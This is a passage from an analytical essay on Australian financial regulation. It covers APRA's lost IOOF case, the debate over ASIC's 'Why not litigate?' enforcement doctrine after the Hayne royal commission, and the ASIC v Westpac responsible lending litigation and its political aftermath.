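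The High Court had held that a trustee deciding whether a member qualifies for a disability benefit must seek out the relevant information. APRA wanted to extend that duty to any decision that might affect the fund's capital. Justice Jagot rejected this as "onerous in the extreme", given how many such decisions a large fund makes every day. She also accepted that the size of a problem affects how much investigation a prudent trustee would undertake. In one incident, IIML's board approved compensation of about A$696,000 from a fund of A$5.15 billion, or roughly 0.014 per cent.

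The judgment defined the covenants more precisely. A decision satisfies the best interests covenant if a trustee could reasonably justify it as in the members' best interests, judged objectively on the circumstances at the time. More than one decision may pass this test, and a trustee does not fail it merely because it could have gathered more information. A trustee fails if its actual purpose was contrary to the members' interests. The conflicts covenant also requires a trustee to recognise a conflict when making a decision and give the members priority. But the conflict must be real and capable of significantly affecting the decision, and APRA had shown only theoretical conflicts.

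IOOF's written conflicts policy required directors to affirm at the end of each trustee meeting that they had put members first. APRA pointed out that the minutes recorded no such affirmation. Justice Jagot found that the policy did not require the minutes to record it, and that breaking the policy would not by itself breach the covenant. In oral argument, APRA came close to conceding that its real concern was poor documentation. Justice Jagot said she would have refused any order if that was the only problem.

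APRA did win one point of law. The trustees argued that their funds' rules excused them from liability unless they had been dishonest, reckless or deliberately careless, none of which APRA had alleged. Justice Jagot held, with some hesitation, that a fund's rules could not override members' right under the Act to sue for their losses. If she had decided otherwise, APRA's case would have failed at the outset.

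### What APRA's inexperience cost it

APRA lost because it had not proved the facts that would show a breach. The breadth of the covenants had little to do with it, since Justice Jagot could say what they required. *APRA does not appeal IOOF judgment; may seek regulatory or legislative changes*, on the barristers' website CommBar Matters, called the judgment a comprehensive rejection of both the allegations and the way APRA ran its case. But the judgment did not find that IOOF had behaved well, as Hilder and Standen (2019) of the law firm MinterEllison pointed out in the title of their note, *Not proven, but not necessarily an endorsement either*.

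APRA's review, finished six months before the judgment, had found weaknesses that could lead to such a loss. Investigators and litigators made up about 3 per cent of staff, and the agency needed to keep its records in a form it could produce in court. The review did not assess the IOOF case, and APRA had outside lawyers and a senior barrister, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation. Still, APRA's case resembled the material a supervisor would use to press a firm for change. A supervisor can do that after reading an incident report and concluding that something is wrong, but a judge needs proof of what happened and of what the firm should have done instead.

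A regulator's first case under a broad duty also affects the cases that follow. When APRA decided not to appeal, it said that courts had not previously tested several of the legal questions (APRA 2019). The judgment answered some of them, mostly in trustees' favour, which made this a damaging case in which to try an ambitious reading of the law on thin evidence. But going to court settled the matter fairly quickly. The judgment came nine and a half months after APRA sued, whereas APRA had been trying to resolve the conflicts of interest at IOOF privately since 2015.

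### "Constructively tough"

The review recommended that APRA stop treating enforcement as a last resort and become "constructively tough". It should act on poor governance and culture as well as financial weakness, and do so well before a firm was in danger of failing. It should also publicise more of its actions, unless publicity threatened stability. A committee led by APRA's most senior officials would decide when to take action, supported by a combined team of investigators and lawyers. The reviewers also wanted the government to provide a separate enforcement fund. They told APRA to accept losing some cases, since a loss can still clarify the law or show that it needs changing. Byres said that APRA would implement all the recommendations.

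Under the new approach, the reviewers still expected APRA to do most of its work informally. They also left supervisors in charge of enforcement strategy, whereas Hayne wanted ASIC to keep its enforcement staff apart from routine contact with firms. Soljo, Bonner-Evans and Trevanion of the law firm Allens judged that the approach did not go as far as ASIC's "Why not litigate?".

In early September 2019, less than three weeks before the IOOF judgment, APRA (2019) revised its enforcement policy to promise more openness about its use of formal powers and stronger action against firms that reported data late or incompletely. According to MinterEllison's *APRA has updated its 'constructively tough' enforcement approach*, APRA cited extra capital requirements for three major banks and a general insurer with weaknesses in risk management or governance as evidence that it had already become tougher.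 Such a requirement makes a firm fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which usually lowers their returns. It suits a supervisor because APRA can impose it without proving a breach in court, but imposing it this way produces no ruling on what the law requires. APRA has no comparable capital requirement to raise for superannuation trustees, and the reviewers concluded it might have to rely more on its legal powers against them.

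## The "Why not litigate?" doctrine and the objections to it

Hayne expected APRA to keep doing most of its work in private, but he wanted a different approach from ASIC. That approach became known by the question "Why not litigate?", which ASIC undertook to ask itself when it believed that a firm had broken the law. The wording was ASIC's, although Hayne supplied most of the reasoning behind it.

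### Where the phrase came from

Hayne had made the point at greater length in the interim report, writing that a regulator that learns of a contravention should ask whether it can make a case and, if so, why it would not be in the public interest to sue. MinterEllison's *Financial Services Royal Commission Interim Report released* (2018) also records that he sought comment on whether ASIC should sue whenever it has a reasonable prospect of proving a breach, unless it decides that suing would be against the public interest.

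ASIC's submission in reply agreed that "why not litigate?" was a proper place to start. According to MinterEllison's *Additional powers (and funding) for ASIC rather than a narrower remit* (2018), ASIC had also begun an internal review. Until the review finished, the chair of its enforcement committee would check every decision to deal with a matter outside court.

ASIC accepted the question "Why not litigate?" but disputed Hayne's account of its past approach. It told the commission that it had litigated twice as often as it had accepted enforceable undertakings (Hastie (2018), in *ASIC concedes it doesn't know how to deter misconduct*). In a speech to banking lawyers the following August, ASIC commissioner Sean Hughes denied that agreement had ever been the regulator's starting point (Hughes (2019), in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*). ASIC's two-to-one ratio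 was not confined to the major banks. For those banks, the interim report had counted 10 civil proceedings over a decade, fewer than the 13 enforceable undertakings, along with 45 infringement notices.

### Hayne's argument

In the final report of the Financial Services Royal Commission, Hayne argued that a regulator exercises public power for public purposes, so it has no private right that it can compromise as it pleases, and that the firms it regulates are not its "clients". By contrast, a homeowner whose builder has botched the roof may sue, settle for half the money or let the matter drop without explaining the decision to anyone.

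Parliament has also set the consequences of a breach. If ASIC and a bank agree on a media release and a modest payment, they replace Parliament's view of the proper consequences with their own. Hayne accepted that there can be good public reasons to do this in a particular case, as prosecutors have always recognised, but he thought the regulator needed one. He wrote that negotiation without enforcement too easily leaves firms thinking that obeying the law is voluntary.

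This part of the argument is weaker for the fairness duty before March 2019, because a breach of that duty alone carried no penalty that a firm could avoid by settling.

Hayne then argued that deterrence depends on public denunciation and punishment. His main evidence was the history of fees for no service, which he thought proved the point "in the clearest possible way". That history is telling, but it is a single example, and he did not support it with research on deterrence. There may not have been much to cite, since ASIC conceded in its submission that there was a "dearth of knowledge and research" about what deters misconduct in the financial sector. His distinction between compensating customers and being held to account, which Monash Lens' *Banking royal commission* highlights, depends less on such research. A firm that refunds a fee is only returning money it should never have had,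 and Hayne pointed out that the refund may be much smaller than what the firm gained.

Hayne also worried about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. He quoted Malcolm Sparrow, an American scholar of regulation, who wrote that "an unconditional preference for negotiated compliance" leaves an agency open to it. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who deal with a bank every week may give too much weight to its past good conduct or explain away something that would alarm an outsider. Sparrow added that companies respond quickly to any sign of softness.

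The capture argument is incomplete as a criticism of ASIC. Hayne showed that ASIC preferred agreement, but not always, since it had sued Westpac before the commission began. *In defence of ASIC*, published in The Conversation during the commission, objected that enforcement outside the courts does not in itself mean that a regulator is captured or weak. The capture argument is sound as a warning about a risk to guard against, which is mostly how Hayne treated capture.

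His last point was that the community also bears the costs of years of negotiation, and of later misconduct that a judgment might have prevented, even though these are harder to see than the cost of a lawsuit.

Hayne was rather hopeful about how easily ASIC could prove its cases. He expected that, more often than not, ASIC would be acting on a breach report from the firm itself and would put that report before the court as its first document. A breach report helps an investigator find the facts, but the regulator still has to prove them. The limits of such evidence became clear less than eight months later, when APRA lost the IOOF case after relying on the company's own documents.

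### The test

In Hayne's final formulation, if ASIC has a reasonable prospect of proving a contravention, it must start from the position that a court should determine the consequences. ASIC can depart from this presumption for a good enough reason. An official who wants to settle must therefore explain why. In Hayne's view, ASIC's habit had been to expect that explanation from officials who wanted to sue.

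The test allows ASIC to settle, before or after it files its case. Hayne required ASIC to decide first what it wanted from the negotiation, as distinct from what it thought the firm would give. He also expected a lawsuit to help customers get their money back, because firms often start repaying, or promise to, before the court fixes a penalty.

ASIC may also decide that suing is against the public interest. Until that is plain, Hayne wanted it to keep every form of enforcement under consideration and work towards a result it had identified. His example was add-on insurance, which lenders sold alongside loans and credit cards to many thousands of people. ASIC's chair, James Shipton, had told him that issues on that scale could look like an overwhelming amount of work. Hayne answered that ASIC should start with the essential character of the conduct, which was selling people insurance they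 could not claim on, and ask which responses suited it. ASIC could then refine the list of responses as it investigated.

Hayne also thought an agency could have "reasonable grounds" to bring a case it could well lose, if the problem was systemic or a ruling would clarify the law. The government's Legal Services Directions require its agencies to get written legal advice that such grounds exist before starting a civil case, and he read the phrase as covering more than the chance of winning. His reading matters for a broad duty because a regulator that sues only when it is confident of winning will seldom find out where the duty's limits are.

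When Hughes spoke in August 2019, ASIC had just used that freedom in a High Court case against Mr Kobelt, a shopkeeper who sold goods on credit under a system called "book-up" to customers in remote South Australia, most of them Anangu people. ASIC argued that this was unconscionable and lost by four judges to three. The decision clarified the law, but against the customers ASIC wanted to protect. Hughes said that ASIC would now take its concerns to the government and others.

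### Recommendation 6.2

Hayne summarised his conclusions about ASIC in a four-part recommendation. ASIC should start by asking whether a court should determine the consequences of a contravention. It should use infringement notices mainly for administrative failings, within the limits already described. When deciding whether to accept an enforceable undertaking, it should consider whether the undertaking would deter the firm and others, and recognise the value of an admission. As far as possible, its enforcement staff should have no other contact with the firms it regulates.

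Hayne sought to prevent capture by giving enforcement staff no responsibility for ASIC's general relationship with a firm. They would still meet the firm about a particular case, but formally and through lawyers. In support, he cited a June 2018 invitation to a meeting headed "AMP Executive Group & ASIC (Reset)". ASIC's internal review, led by its deputy chair, Daniel Crennan, had already proposed a separate Office of Enforcement, which ASIC later created.

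Separation mattered more because ASIC was also increasing its contact with the banks. In October 2018 it began sending supervisors into the four major banks and AMP. Hughes reported that by June 2019 they had spent more than 119 days on site and met 425 banking staff. Regular contact of this kind worried Hayne, though it may well be good supervision.

He also worried about ASIC's new layer of executive directors, all of whom it had appointed from its existing senior staff without inviting applications. If a recommendation passes through many people, the person who finally decides may never learn the real reasons for it, and may be hard to hold accountable for the result.

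### The agency Hayne held in reserve

Hayne considered taking the decision to sue away from ASIC. Australia already separates investigation from prosecution for serious crimes, and he outlined a similar arrangement for civil penalties. ASIC would investigate and, once the evidence reached a set threshold, send a brief to a specialist civil enforcement agency, which would decide whether to go to court. ASIC would keep its other powers, including licensing.

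One reason to consider such an agency was the growth of civil penalty law. Civil penalties were rare in federal statutes for about ninety years after Australia federated in 1901. Parliament introduced them into company law in the early 1990s for directors who breached their duties, and by late 2018 a bill before Parliament proposed 37 more civil penalty provisions for the Corporations Act alone. Courts had meanwhile developed special rules for these cases, which are civil in form but penal in purpose. A specialist agency would build up expertise in those rules, and the banks would find it harder to capture because it would have no continuing relationship with them.

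Hayne decided against taking away ASIC's power to sue for penalties, at least for the time being. Without that power, ASIC's other tools might be less effective, since much of the force of a warning comes from what the same regulator can do next. ASIC had also admitted that it needed to change, and he thought it should have time to show that it could. If after some years it was still not enforcing the law sufficiently, he thought the government should reconsider the idea.

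*James Hardie and the Problems of the Australian Civil Penalties Regime* (Comino 2014) had earlier mentioned the possibility of giving ASIC its own criminal prosecutors, so that it would not have to work through the Director of Public Prosecutions on serious matters. Comino thought ASIC's threats would be more credible if it escalated more readily. Hayne also wanted credible threats, but under his reserve plan another agency would have decided whether to carry out the most important civil ones.

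### Persuasion before punishment

The enforcement pyramid comes from responsive regulation, a theory that the Australian scholar John Braithwaite helped develop. In its submission to Hayne, ASIC quoted Braithwaite's view that using the most severe sanction every time would be unaffordable, unworkable and counterproductive.

On this view, a presumption in favour of court starts near the top of the enforcement pyramid, when it should start at the bottom. Most firms will correct a problem when the regulator points it out, and punishing them anyway uses money needed to deal with those that won't. The presumption also removes much of the reward for cooperating, because a firm that fixes a problem at once may be taken to court just like one that stalled. *Why not litigate?*, an article in the lawyers' magazine *LSJ*, asked whether Hayne's approach "up-ends" the pyramid or is only meant to "re-boot"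 it.

Hayne's answer was closer to the second. He accepted the enforcement pyramid and objected only that ASIC so rarely used the severe sanctions at the top of it against large firms. ASIC conceded in its own submission that the pyramid works only if the regulator is clearly willing to use those sanctions.

Some disagreement remains. In LSJ's account of responsive regulation, escalation depends mainly on how the firm responds, while under Hayne's approach it depends more on what the firm did and how large it is. A major bank that commits a serious breach for the first time, reports it promptly and repays everyone would have a good claim to leniency from a responsive regulator, but Hayne would still begin with the court. His reason was general deterrence, since the penalty is also meant for other banks, which have not yet had a chance to respond well or badly.

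Some who reasoned from responsive regulation did not oppose the doctrine. Peake (2020), in *Testing the Regulator's Priorities*, asked whether ASIC should put compensating victims ahead of sanctioning wrongdoers. The article concluded, as quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2022), that a compensation-first policy would deliver redress effectively but would interfere too much with the regulator's other aims. The Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation at the University of New South Wales took a middle position. According to MinterEllison's *UNSW recommendations to address 'conflicted remuneration'* (2018), it wanted ASIC to keep a wide range of techniques and pursue penalties more, and it asked the government to guarantee the funding.

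### Cost, delay and the risk of losing

ASIC's record before 2018 gave sceptics many reasons to doubt the value of litigation. In 2006 it sued the mining company Fortescue and its chairman, Andrew Forrest, over announcements that agreements with three Chinese state-owned companies were binding contracts. Seven senior barristers reviewed ASIC's written claim, and ASIC spent a reported A$30 million. In 2012 the High Court ruled against ASIC and criticised the claim for mixing up an allegation of fraud with one of carelessness. ASIC did win its case over James Hardie's misleading statements about the money the company had set aside for asbestos victims. But nearly six years after ASIC sued, an appeal court cut the penalties on the non-executive directors from A$30,000 each to A$25,000 or A$20,000. Comino cites an estimate that civil penalty cases took about seven years on average at the time.

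The Conversation warned that more litigation could mean delay, smaller compensation and less money for detecting misconduct. The last is the most serious, as the inequality used earlier for AAI's notices shows. Deterrence depends on *p* × *S*, the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. Going to court raises *S*, but if the cases are so expensive that ASIC catches fewer firms, *p* falls. If court penalties are three times as large as negotiated payments and ASIC can deal with only half as many firms, *p* × *S* still rises by half. If it can deal with only a quarter as many, *p* × *S* falls by a quarter.

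Litigation is probably the better choice against large banks, because the negotiated payments were so small. *p* would have to fall hugely to cancel out the difference between A$43,200 and even a modest court penalty. The calculation is much closer for small firms, because a fixed notice might be a real punishment for them, which is a reason to apply the doctrine mainly to large firms.

Hayne was one of the five High Court judges who decided the Fortescue case, and his reply to the cost objection seems to reflect that experience. He said a regulator must know which conduct it alleges, which law that conduct broke and how it will prove the critical facts. He thought ASIC might have paid too little attention to these questions in some past cases, and that it should respond by preparing more precise cases rather than by settling.

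Good preparation won't remove all the delay. Individual defendants in civil penalty cases can refuse to give evidence that might expose them to a penalty, so the regulator may not learn their defence until the trial. Hughes wanted ASIC, when appropriate, to pursue executives as well as companies, because shareholders bear a company's fine and the people responsible may hardly notice it. Pursuing executives is sensible as deterrence, but individuals are the hardest defendants to sue quickly.

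L'Estrange and Moloney (2019), lawyers at Jones Day, argued in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission Should Ponder Overseas Failure* that British and American regulators had turned to the courts after the global financial crisis and decided ten years later that there were better ways. They called ASIC's policy an "inflexible mantra". The comparison is worth taking seriously, but when a regulator starts settling after ten years of suing, firms know that it will sue. ASIC had no such reputation with the major banks in 2018.

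### Will firms stop cooperating?

ASIC learns of many breaches from the firms themselves. If a breach report is likely to be used as evidence in a penalty case, a firm has a reason to investigate slowly, let its lawyers draft the report and admit as little as possible. A firm that expects a trial may also be reluctant to pay refunds, because it may not want to concede that it owes anyone money. Several parties made this argument to ASIC after the commission.

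Hughes replied that refusing to cooperate would be illegal, illogical and "highly risky". The law required licensees to report significant breaches, and failing to report now carried a civil penalty. ASIC would also take early reporting and cooperation into account in choosing what action to bring and what to ask the court for. This brings some responsive regulation back into the doctrine, since a firm could still get milder treatment by cooperating.

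Hughes also said that breach reports from financial services licensees had risen by more than 50 per cent in a year and by 99 per cent in two years. The feared drop in reporting had plainly not happened by August 2019, but the rise is weak evidence that the doctrine encouraged candour. Hughes suggested that the royal commission had prompted firms to disclose old problems, and he said that they were no quicker overall to identify or report a breach. The number of reports also does not measure how frank they were.

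Firms were already less candid with ASIC than the objection assumes. In September 2018 ASIC found that the major banks took more than four and a half years on average to identify an incident that might be a breach, and then another 150 days to investigate it before reporting. Those averages come from the years of negotiation, when ASIC took no licensee to court for reporting late, even though, as Hastie noted, it believed firms often reported late.

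### Defensive compliance and commercial certainty

A firm that expects to be sued may also change how it treats customers, sometimes for the worse. It may spend more on records that would look good in court than on the service itself, or withdraw from useful business where the law is unclear. Its staff may ask whether the firm could defend a practice when they should be asking whether it is fair. Money Management's *Time for ASIC to end the chest-beating* (2019) made a related complaint that an adversarial approach endangered commercial certainty and lower business costs, both of which ASIC must strive for under its statute.

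It also reported the Law Council of Australia's objection that threatening parties for exercising their legal rights had no place in the justice system. As a government agency, ASIC must act as a "model litigant", which broadly means dealing fairly with its opponents and not abusing its power. Hayne saw no conflict between that duty and starting from the presumption that ASIC should litigate. A regulator can litigate both firmly and fairly, but the Law Council's concern about tone was reasonable.

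Hayne took almost the opposite view on certainty. He wrote that when ASIC accepts an undertaking without an admission, neither ASIC nor the firm nor the rest of the market can be sure that the conduct was wrongful. A judgment settles the question for everyone, but until then firms have to live with the uncertainty, possibly through several appeals.

The objection that litigation encourages defensive compliance is stronger for some cases than for others. No bank needs to withdraw a useful product because a court might punish it for charging fees to dead customers. But where honest firms disagree about what a broad duty requires, a penalty case can make them overcautious, and these are also the cases where they would learn most from a ruling. A regulator can reduce this problem by saying openly that it is testing the law and by asking for a modest penalty, or none.

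### "Litigate everything"

Many people read "Why not litigate?" as an instruction to litigate. An article in Legal Business, for example, described Hayne as advising ASIC to pursue litigation "as a first response". ASIC had encouraged this reading to some extent. Crennan spoke of a deliberate shift towards a "more litigation-oriented agency", and ASIC said it would take up to 50 matters to court in the coming months, as L'Estrange and Moloney reported.

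In his 2019 speech, Hughes said the policy was neither "litigate first" nor "litigate everything", which would be wrong in principle and unaffordable. He called it a procedural discipline and compared it to Socratic questioning. Hayne's text supports him, since it keeps infringement notices for late returns and allows undertakings in some cases.

But Hughes's version of the test was weaker than Hayne's. He said that ASIC would ask "why not litigate?" once it was satisfied that a breach was more likely than not and that pursuing the matter would be in the public interest. He pointed to the federal prosecutors' policy for judging the public interest, which lists more than twenty factors, including the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed and the alternatives available.

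Under Hayne's test, a reasonable prospect of proving the breach is enough to raise the presumption in favour of suing, and the public interest is a possible reason not to sue. In Hughes's version, ASIC must find that action is in the public interest before it asks "why not litigate?" By then it has made most of the decision, and an official who would rather settle can do so at the earlier stage without having to answer the question. The difference may have been small in practice, since the same people would weigh much the same factors under either wording, but the doctrine was meant to change officials' starting point.

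### Culture or rules?

Hayne blamed ASIC's culture for how rarely it sued large firms, because its written policies "were not unorthodox". If the policies allowed lawsuits, something else must have discouraged staff from suing.

The inference is reasonable but incomplete. A policy that permits both suing and settling leaves the choice to staff, and the old policy encouraged them to settle with banks by making the length and expense of a hearing a consideration. It could be orthodox and still reinforce the habit of settling. Hayne's remedy was partly a change of rules, since Recommendation 6.2 sets a new default and he asked ASIC to rewrite its policy on infringement notices.

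The statutes were also at fault. Hughes said that many of the matters the commission referred to ASIC, and many that ASIC had earlier resolved through undertakings and refunds, concerned the general duties in section 912A. Breaching those duties carried no penalty at the time, so a change in enforcement culture could not have produced one.

The cases described earlier help to separate the two causes. AAI's advertising fell under a provision with a substantial penalty, so Parliament was not to blame for ASIC's decision to use notices. The missing penalty was a real obstacle when ASIC accepted undertakings from ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank companies, though its later case against the NAB trustees suggests that it could at least have looked for another provision sooner.

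## ASIC v Westpac on responsible lending: a settlement refused and a case lost

ASIC sued Westpac over its home loans on 1 March 2017. Breaches of the lending duty already carried a civil penalty, unlike breaches of the fairness duty, where the lack of one had limited ASIC's action. But a judge refused to approve a A$35 million settlement, ASIC lost the trial and the appeal, and the government then tried to abolish the lending duty for most loans.

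### The duty and the spending benchmark

The National Consumer Credit Protection Act requires a lender, before making a loan, to make reasonable inquiries about the consumer's needs and finances and take reasonable steps to verify the finances. The lender must then assess whether the loan would be "unsuitable", for example because the consumer probably couldn't make the repayments, or could do so only with "substantial hardship". Section 128 prohibits lending without this assessment, while section 133 prohibits unsuitable loans. A lender that skips the assessment therefore breaks the law even if the consumer can easily afford the loan.

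The Act does not say how to carry out the assessment. Westpac used a computer system that applied more than 200 rules to each application, according to Justice Nye Perram's trial judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)* (2019). The system could approve an application subject to further checks, refuse it or refer it to a credit officer. Between December 2011 and March 2015 Westpac made 261,987 home loans that the system had approved without a referral. The most important rule was roughly this:

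monthly surplus = income − (loan repayments + other commitments + benchmark living expenses + a buffer for higher interest rates)

Westpac asked customers what they spent on things such as groceries, schooling, childcare, insurance and holidays, but it did not put those figures into the formula. It used the Household Expenditure Measure, a benchmark that the Melbourne Institute, a research body, had developed for the major lenders. The benchmark adds median spending on basics such as food and utilities to 25th-percentile spending on things like restaurant meals, and leaves out items such as overseas travel. Westpac's version varied with the customer's location and family but not with income, so a surgeon and a cleaner with similar families in the same city would have had the same assumed living expenses.

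A different rule used the customer's own figures and referred an application to a credit officer if declared expenses exceeded 70 per cent of income.

ASIC also objected to how Westpac assessed 154,351 loans that began with an interest-only period. Westpac calculated the repayments as if the customer would pay off the principal over the whole term, although the customer would have only the years left after the interest-only period. For one loan, Westpac's method gave A$6,267 a month, but the customer would have to pay A$7,709 once that period ended.

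### The settlement

In September 2018 Westpac admitted that it had breached the lending laws and agreed to pay A$35 million. Bloomberg's *Westpac Admits Lending Breaches, Settles for $25 Million Penalty* (2018), whose headline gives the sum in US dollars, quotes ASIC calling the outcome "a warning to all lenders". This was a consent case, in which the firm admits breaches and both sides propose a penalty that a judge must still approve. Because neither side would argue against the deal, Justice Perram appointed two independent barristers to help him examine it. The parties' real positions became reasonably clear to him only after three days of hearings.

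Justice Perram refused the settlement on 13 November 2018. He explained in *Australian Securities & Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2018) that the parties agreed Westpac had broken section 128 but disagreed about why, and about how many loans were unlawful. ASIC thought a lender had to take the customer's financial information into account, so all 261,987 loans were breaches. Westpac thought it had to use the information only where that was rational, and accepted that 5,041 loans were unlawful on that reading.

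Westpac got its number by comparing the benchmark with the living expenses customers had declared. In 211,937 cases the customer had declared less than the benchmark, so using the benchmark made Westpac more cautious. In another 45,009 the customer had declared more, but the system would have reached the same result with the declared figure. The declared figure would have sent the application to a credit officer in only the remaining 5,041 cases. Nobody told the judge what the officer would have decided, or whether any of those loans was unsuitable.

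The proposed court declaration described the breach as the use of the benchmark, which avoided the disagreement. But a lender breaches section 128 by making a loan without a proper assessment, not by using a benchmark, and the declaration did not mention any loans. Justice Perram observed that it could describe a bank that had made two loans, 50,000 or none.

He could not judge the penalty either. A$35 million works out at about A$6,900 a loan on Westpac's count and A$134 on ASIC's, before allowing for the interest-only loans that the same sum covered. The parties had also not explained why Westpac preferred the benchmark, and they declined when he invited them to. Westpac might have thought customers' own figures unreliable, or wanted to save work, or wanted to make as many loans as possible, and these motives would deserve very different penalties. He accepted that courts should encourage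 settlements but would not become "a rubber stamp".

If ASIC had accepted an enforceable undertaking, no judge would have reviewed it, so nobody would have had to answer these questions. Despite the record penalty and the admission, the proposed settlement had the same main weakness as the fees-for-no-service undertakings. Other lenders would have known that Westpac had paid A$35 million over its use of the benchmark, but not when they could use the benchmark themselves.

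### The trial

The trial took six days in May 2019. The day before it began, ASIC dropped its claims that particular loans were unsuitable. A Westpac risk manager had given evidence that a credit officer would have approved every one of them. ASIC still argued that Westpac's method was unlawful, in what Justice Perram called a case about the lending laws "without any allegation of irresponsible lending".

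He dismissed the case on 13 August. In his view, the Act required Westpac to ask whether the customer would be unable to repay, or could repay only with substantial hardship, but did not require it to use declared living expenses to decide this. A lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process", he wrote, but it cannot make unsuitable loans.

He reasoned that people can cut their spending. Suppose someone earns A$4,000 a month after tax, spends A$1,600 and wants a loan with repayments of A$2,500. They would be A$100 short each month, but if they spend A$200 on gym memberships, they could cancel those and afford the loan. In the passage that gave the case its nickname, "wagyu and shiraz", he wrote that he might dine on both every day but could eat more modestly if he really wanted a new home. What someone spends on food does not show the least they could spend. He also found that Westpac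 had in fact considered declared expenses, through the 70 per cent rule.

ASIC weakened its case by accepting that Westpac could use the benchmark, that the bank didn't have to use everything it had learned about a customer, and that the choice of method was "legitimately up to the lender". These concessions made it hard for ASIC to explain why Westpac had to use living expenses in particular.

ASIC also relied on remarks in four earlier judgments that supported its reading. One defendant had not defended the case, two had agreed the outcome with ASIC, and in the fourth case the parties had not disputed the point. Justice Perram held that the four decisions had "no value in the present contest". ASIC had collected penalties in such cases for years without obtaining a ruling that would help it against a lender that contested the case.

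### The split appeal

ASIC appealed, and Federal Court judges Middleton, Gleeson and Lee ruled against it by two to one on 26 June 2020 in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020). All three agreed that Westpac could assess interest-only loans as it had, but they disagreed about living expenses.

Justice Gleeson, in the majority, held that the Act let a lender decide what inquiries to make and how to verify the answers, as long as it acted reasonably. The lender could also decide how to use the results, provided it actually assessed whether the loan would be unsuitable for the particular customer. She thought Westpac had done so, because the formula used each customer's income, repayments and other commitments. ASIC had pointed out that some people have expenses they can't cut, such as medical bills or the support of elderly relatives. She said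 ASIC had not shown that the system was realistically likely to approve an unsuitable loan for such a person.

Justice Lee agreed, adding that people who face punishment should be able to tell what the law requires of them and that the Act did not specify which information Westpac had to use. If Parliament had meant to make the steps perfectly clear, he wrote, "that effort miscarried". He thought a court choosing between two tenable readings of a provision should bear in mind that Parliament would be expected to state a punishable obligation clearly. This principle matters for any broad duty with a penalty attached, and it gives defendants an advantage in test cases because the regulator is usually asking the court to decide what an unclear provision means.

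Justice Middleton dissented. He thought Parliament had made the assessment a separate duty so that lenders would identify unsuitable loans before making them. A lender therefore had to consider the actual customer, including what that customer spent. Some customers could give up luxuries such as wagyu and others wouldn't, and the lender could not tell which without looking at their spending. He regarded the 70 per cent rule as only a way of choosing which applications a person should read, since it ignored the size of the proposed repayments. His reading still left lenders plenty of freedom. If a customer declared less than the benchmark, Westpac could use the higher benchmark as a precaution, and if the customer declared more, it could ask whether they were able to cut back.

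The dissent is more persuasive on declared living expenses. Justice Perram's examples, such as the borrower who could give up wagyu beef to buy a home, show that declared expenses can't settle whether someone can afford a loan, but they don't show that a lender can sensibly ignore them. The majority answered that the Act did not clearly require a lender to use the figures, even if doing so was sensible.

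ASIC won one point on appeal. Justice Perram had rejected its argument that a defective assessment amounts to no assessment, but the appeal judges held that a lender breaches section 128 if it makes a loan after an assessment that falls short of what the Act requires. Lenders could still choose how to carry out the assessment, but they couldn't treat it as a formality.

### The political cost

The courts ordered ASIC to pay Westpac's legal costs for both the trial and the appeal, and ASIC also lost the A$35 million penalty. On 22 July 2020 ASIC announced that it would not take the case to the High Court, saying it was mindful of the extra time this would take in "current challenging economic circumstances" (ASIC, 2020).

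ASIC had also been under pressure to stop. *Regulator won't appeal 'wagyu and shiraz' case* (Kehoe, 2020) reported that the heads of the Reserve Bank and the Treasury had privately warned ASIC's chair that an appeal could discourage lending during the pandemic. The government senator who chaired the parliamentary committee overseeing ASIC asked whether it was time "to accept the umpire's verdict". Emails released by the Australian Treasury (2020) show that its officials sent a ministerial briefing on the appeal, as requested, ten days after the judgment. ASIC is independent of ministers, and most of its commissioners reportedly voted to stop, but it had just lost twice and was poorly placed to resist the pressure.

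Two months later the government announced that it would remove the responsible lending duties for everything except small loans and consumer leases. In *Simplifying access to credit for consumers and small business* (2020), the Australian Treasury complained that a principles-based regime had become "overly prescriptive" and promised to replace "lender beware" with "borrower responsibility". The complaint was odd so soon after the Federal Court had held that the Act did not prescribe a method, though the Treasurer also cited the Reserve Bank governor's view that banks were lending less for fear of breaking the rules.

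The government proposed almost the opposite of what Hayne had advised. He had recommended leaving the duty to assess unsuitability unchanged. While the case was still before the court, he had also written that Parliament should promptly fill any gap the case revealed in the duties to inquire and verify.

The bill would have left banks subject only to APRA's lending standards. In *National Consumer Credit Protection Amendment (Supporting Economic Recovery) Bill 2020*, a briefing for members of parliament, Pyburne pointed out that breaching those standards carried no civil penalty and that they gave individual borrowers no legal rights. But in its guidance APRA expected banks to use the higher of the customer's declared expenses and a suitably adjusted benchmark, which was stricter than the rule ASIC had unsuccessfully argued was in the Act. Opponents of the bill doubted that the responsible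 lending duties were restricting credit. Greens senators cited official figures showing that new housing loans had grown by 44 per cent in a year.

The lower house passed the bill on 15 March 2021. In the Senate the government needed support from three of the five minor-party and independent senators, and MPA's *One Nation scuttles government plan to ditch responsible lending laws* reported that four of them were opposed or unconvinced. The Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that parliament ended in 2022, according to the Parliament of Australia's official record. The credit law remains in use. In May 2026 McEvoy found in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026) that Westpac had breached it by answering customers' hardship notices late or not at all. The bank had largely admitted this.

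It is hard to know how far the lost case encouraged the attempted repeal. The government's stated reason was economic recovery, and a win for ASIC might have made the banks lobby harder. But the defeat made it easier to present the lending rules as regulatory overreach.

### Overreach or a proper test?

The charge of overreach rests mainly on how ASIC framed the case. It alleged 261,987 breaches, though the benchmark had made Westpac more cautious on about four in five of the loans involved. It did not try to prove that anyone had suffered. It may also have chosen the wrong part of the Act. In its final report, the Financial Services Royal Commission noted that the agreed facts did not mention the duty to verify a customer's finances, and Hayne thought that a benchmark could never count as verification. Justice Perram also noted that ASIC had not accused Westpac of failing to ask customers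 which expenses they could cut. The duties to inquire and to verify require "reasonable" steps, so a court would have had to decide whether Westpac's were good enough.

After the trial, ASIC defended the lawsuit by arguing that regulators should test what the law means, according to MinterEllison's *ASIC's responsible lending test case failed (but it's still a live issue)* (2019). The question was worth asking because every large lender used automated systems and no court had properly considered what the Act required of them. ASIC's reading was at least arguable, since an appeal judge agreed with it on living expenses. Hayne had thought that uncertain cases could be worth bringing to test the law.

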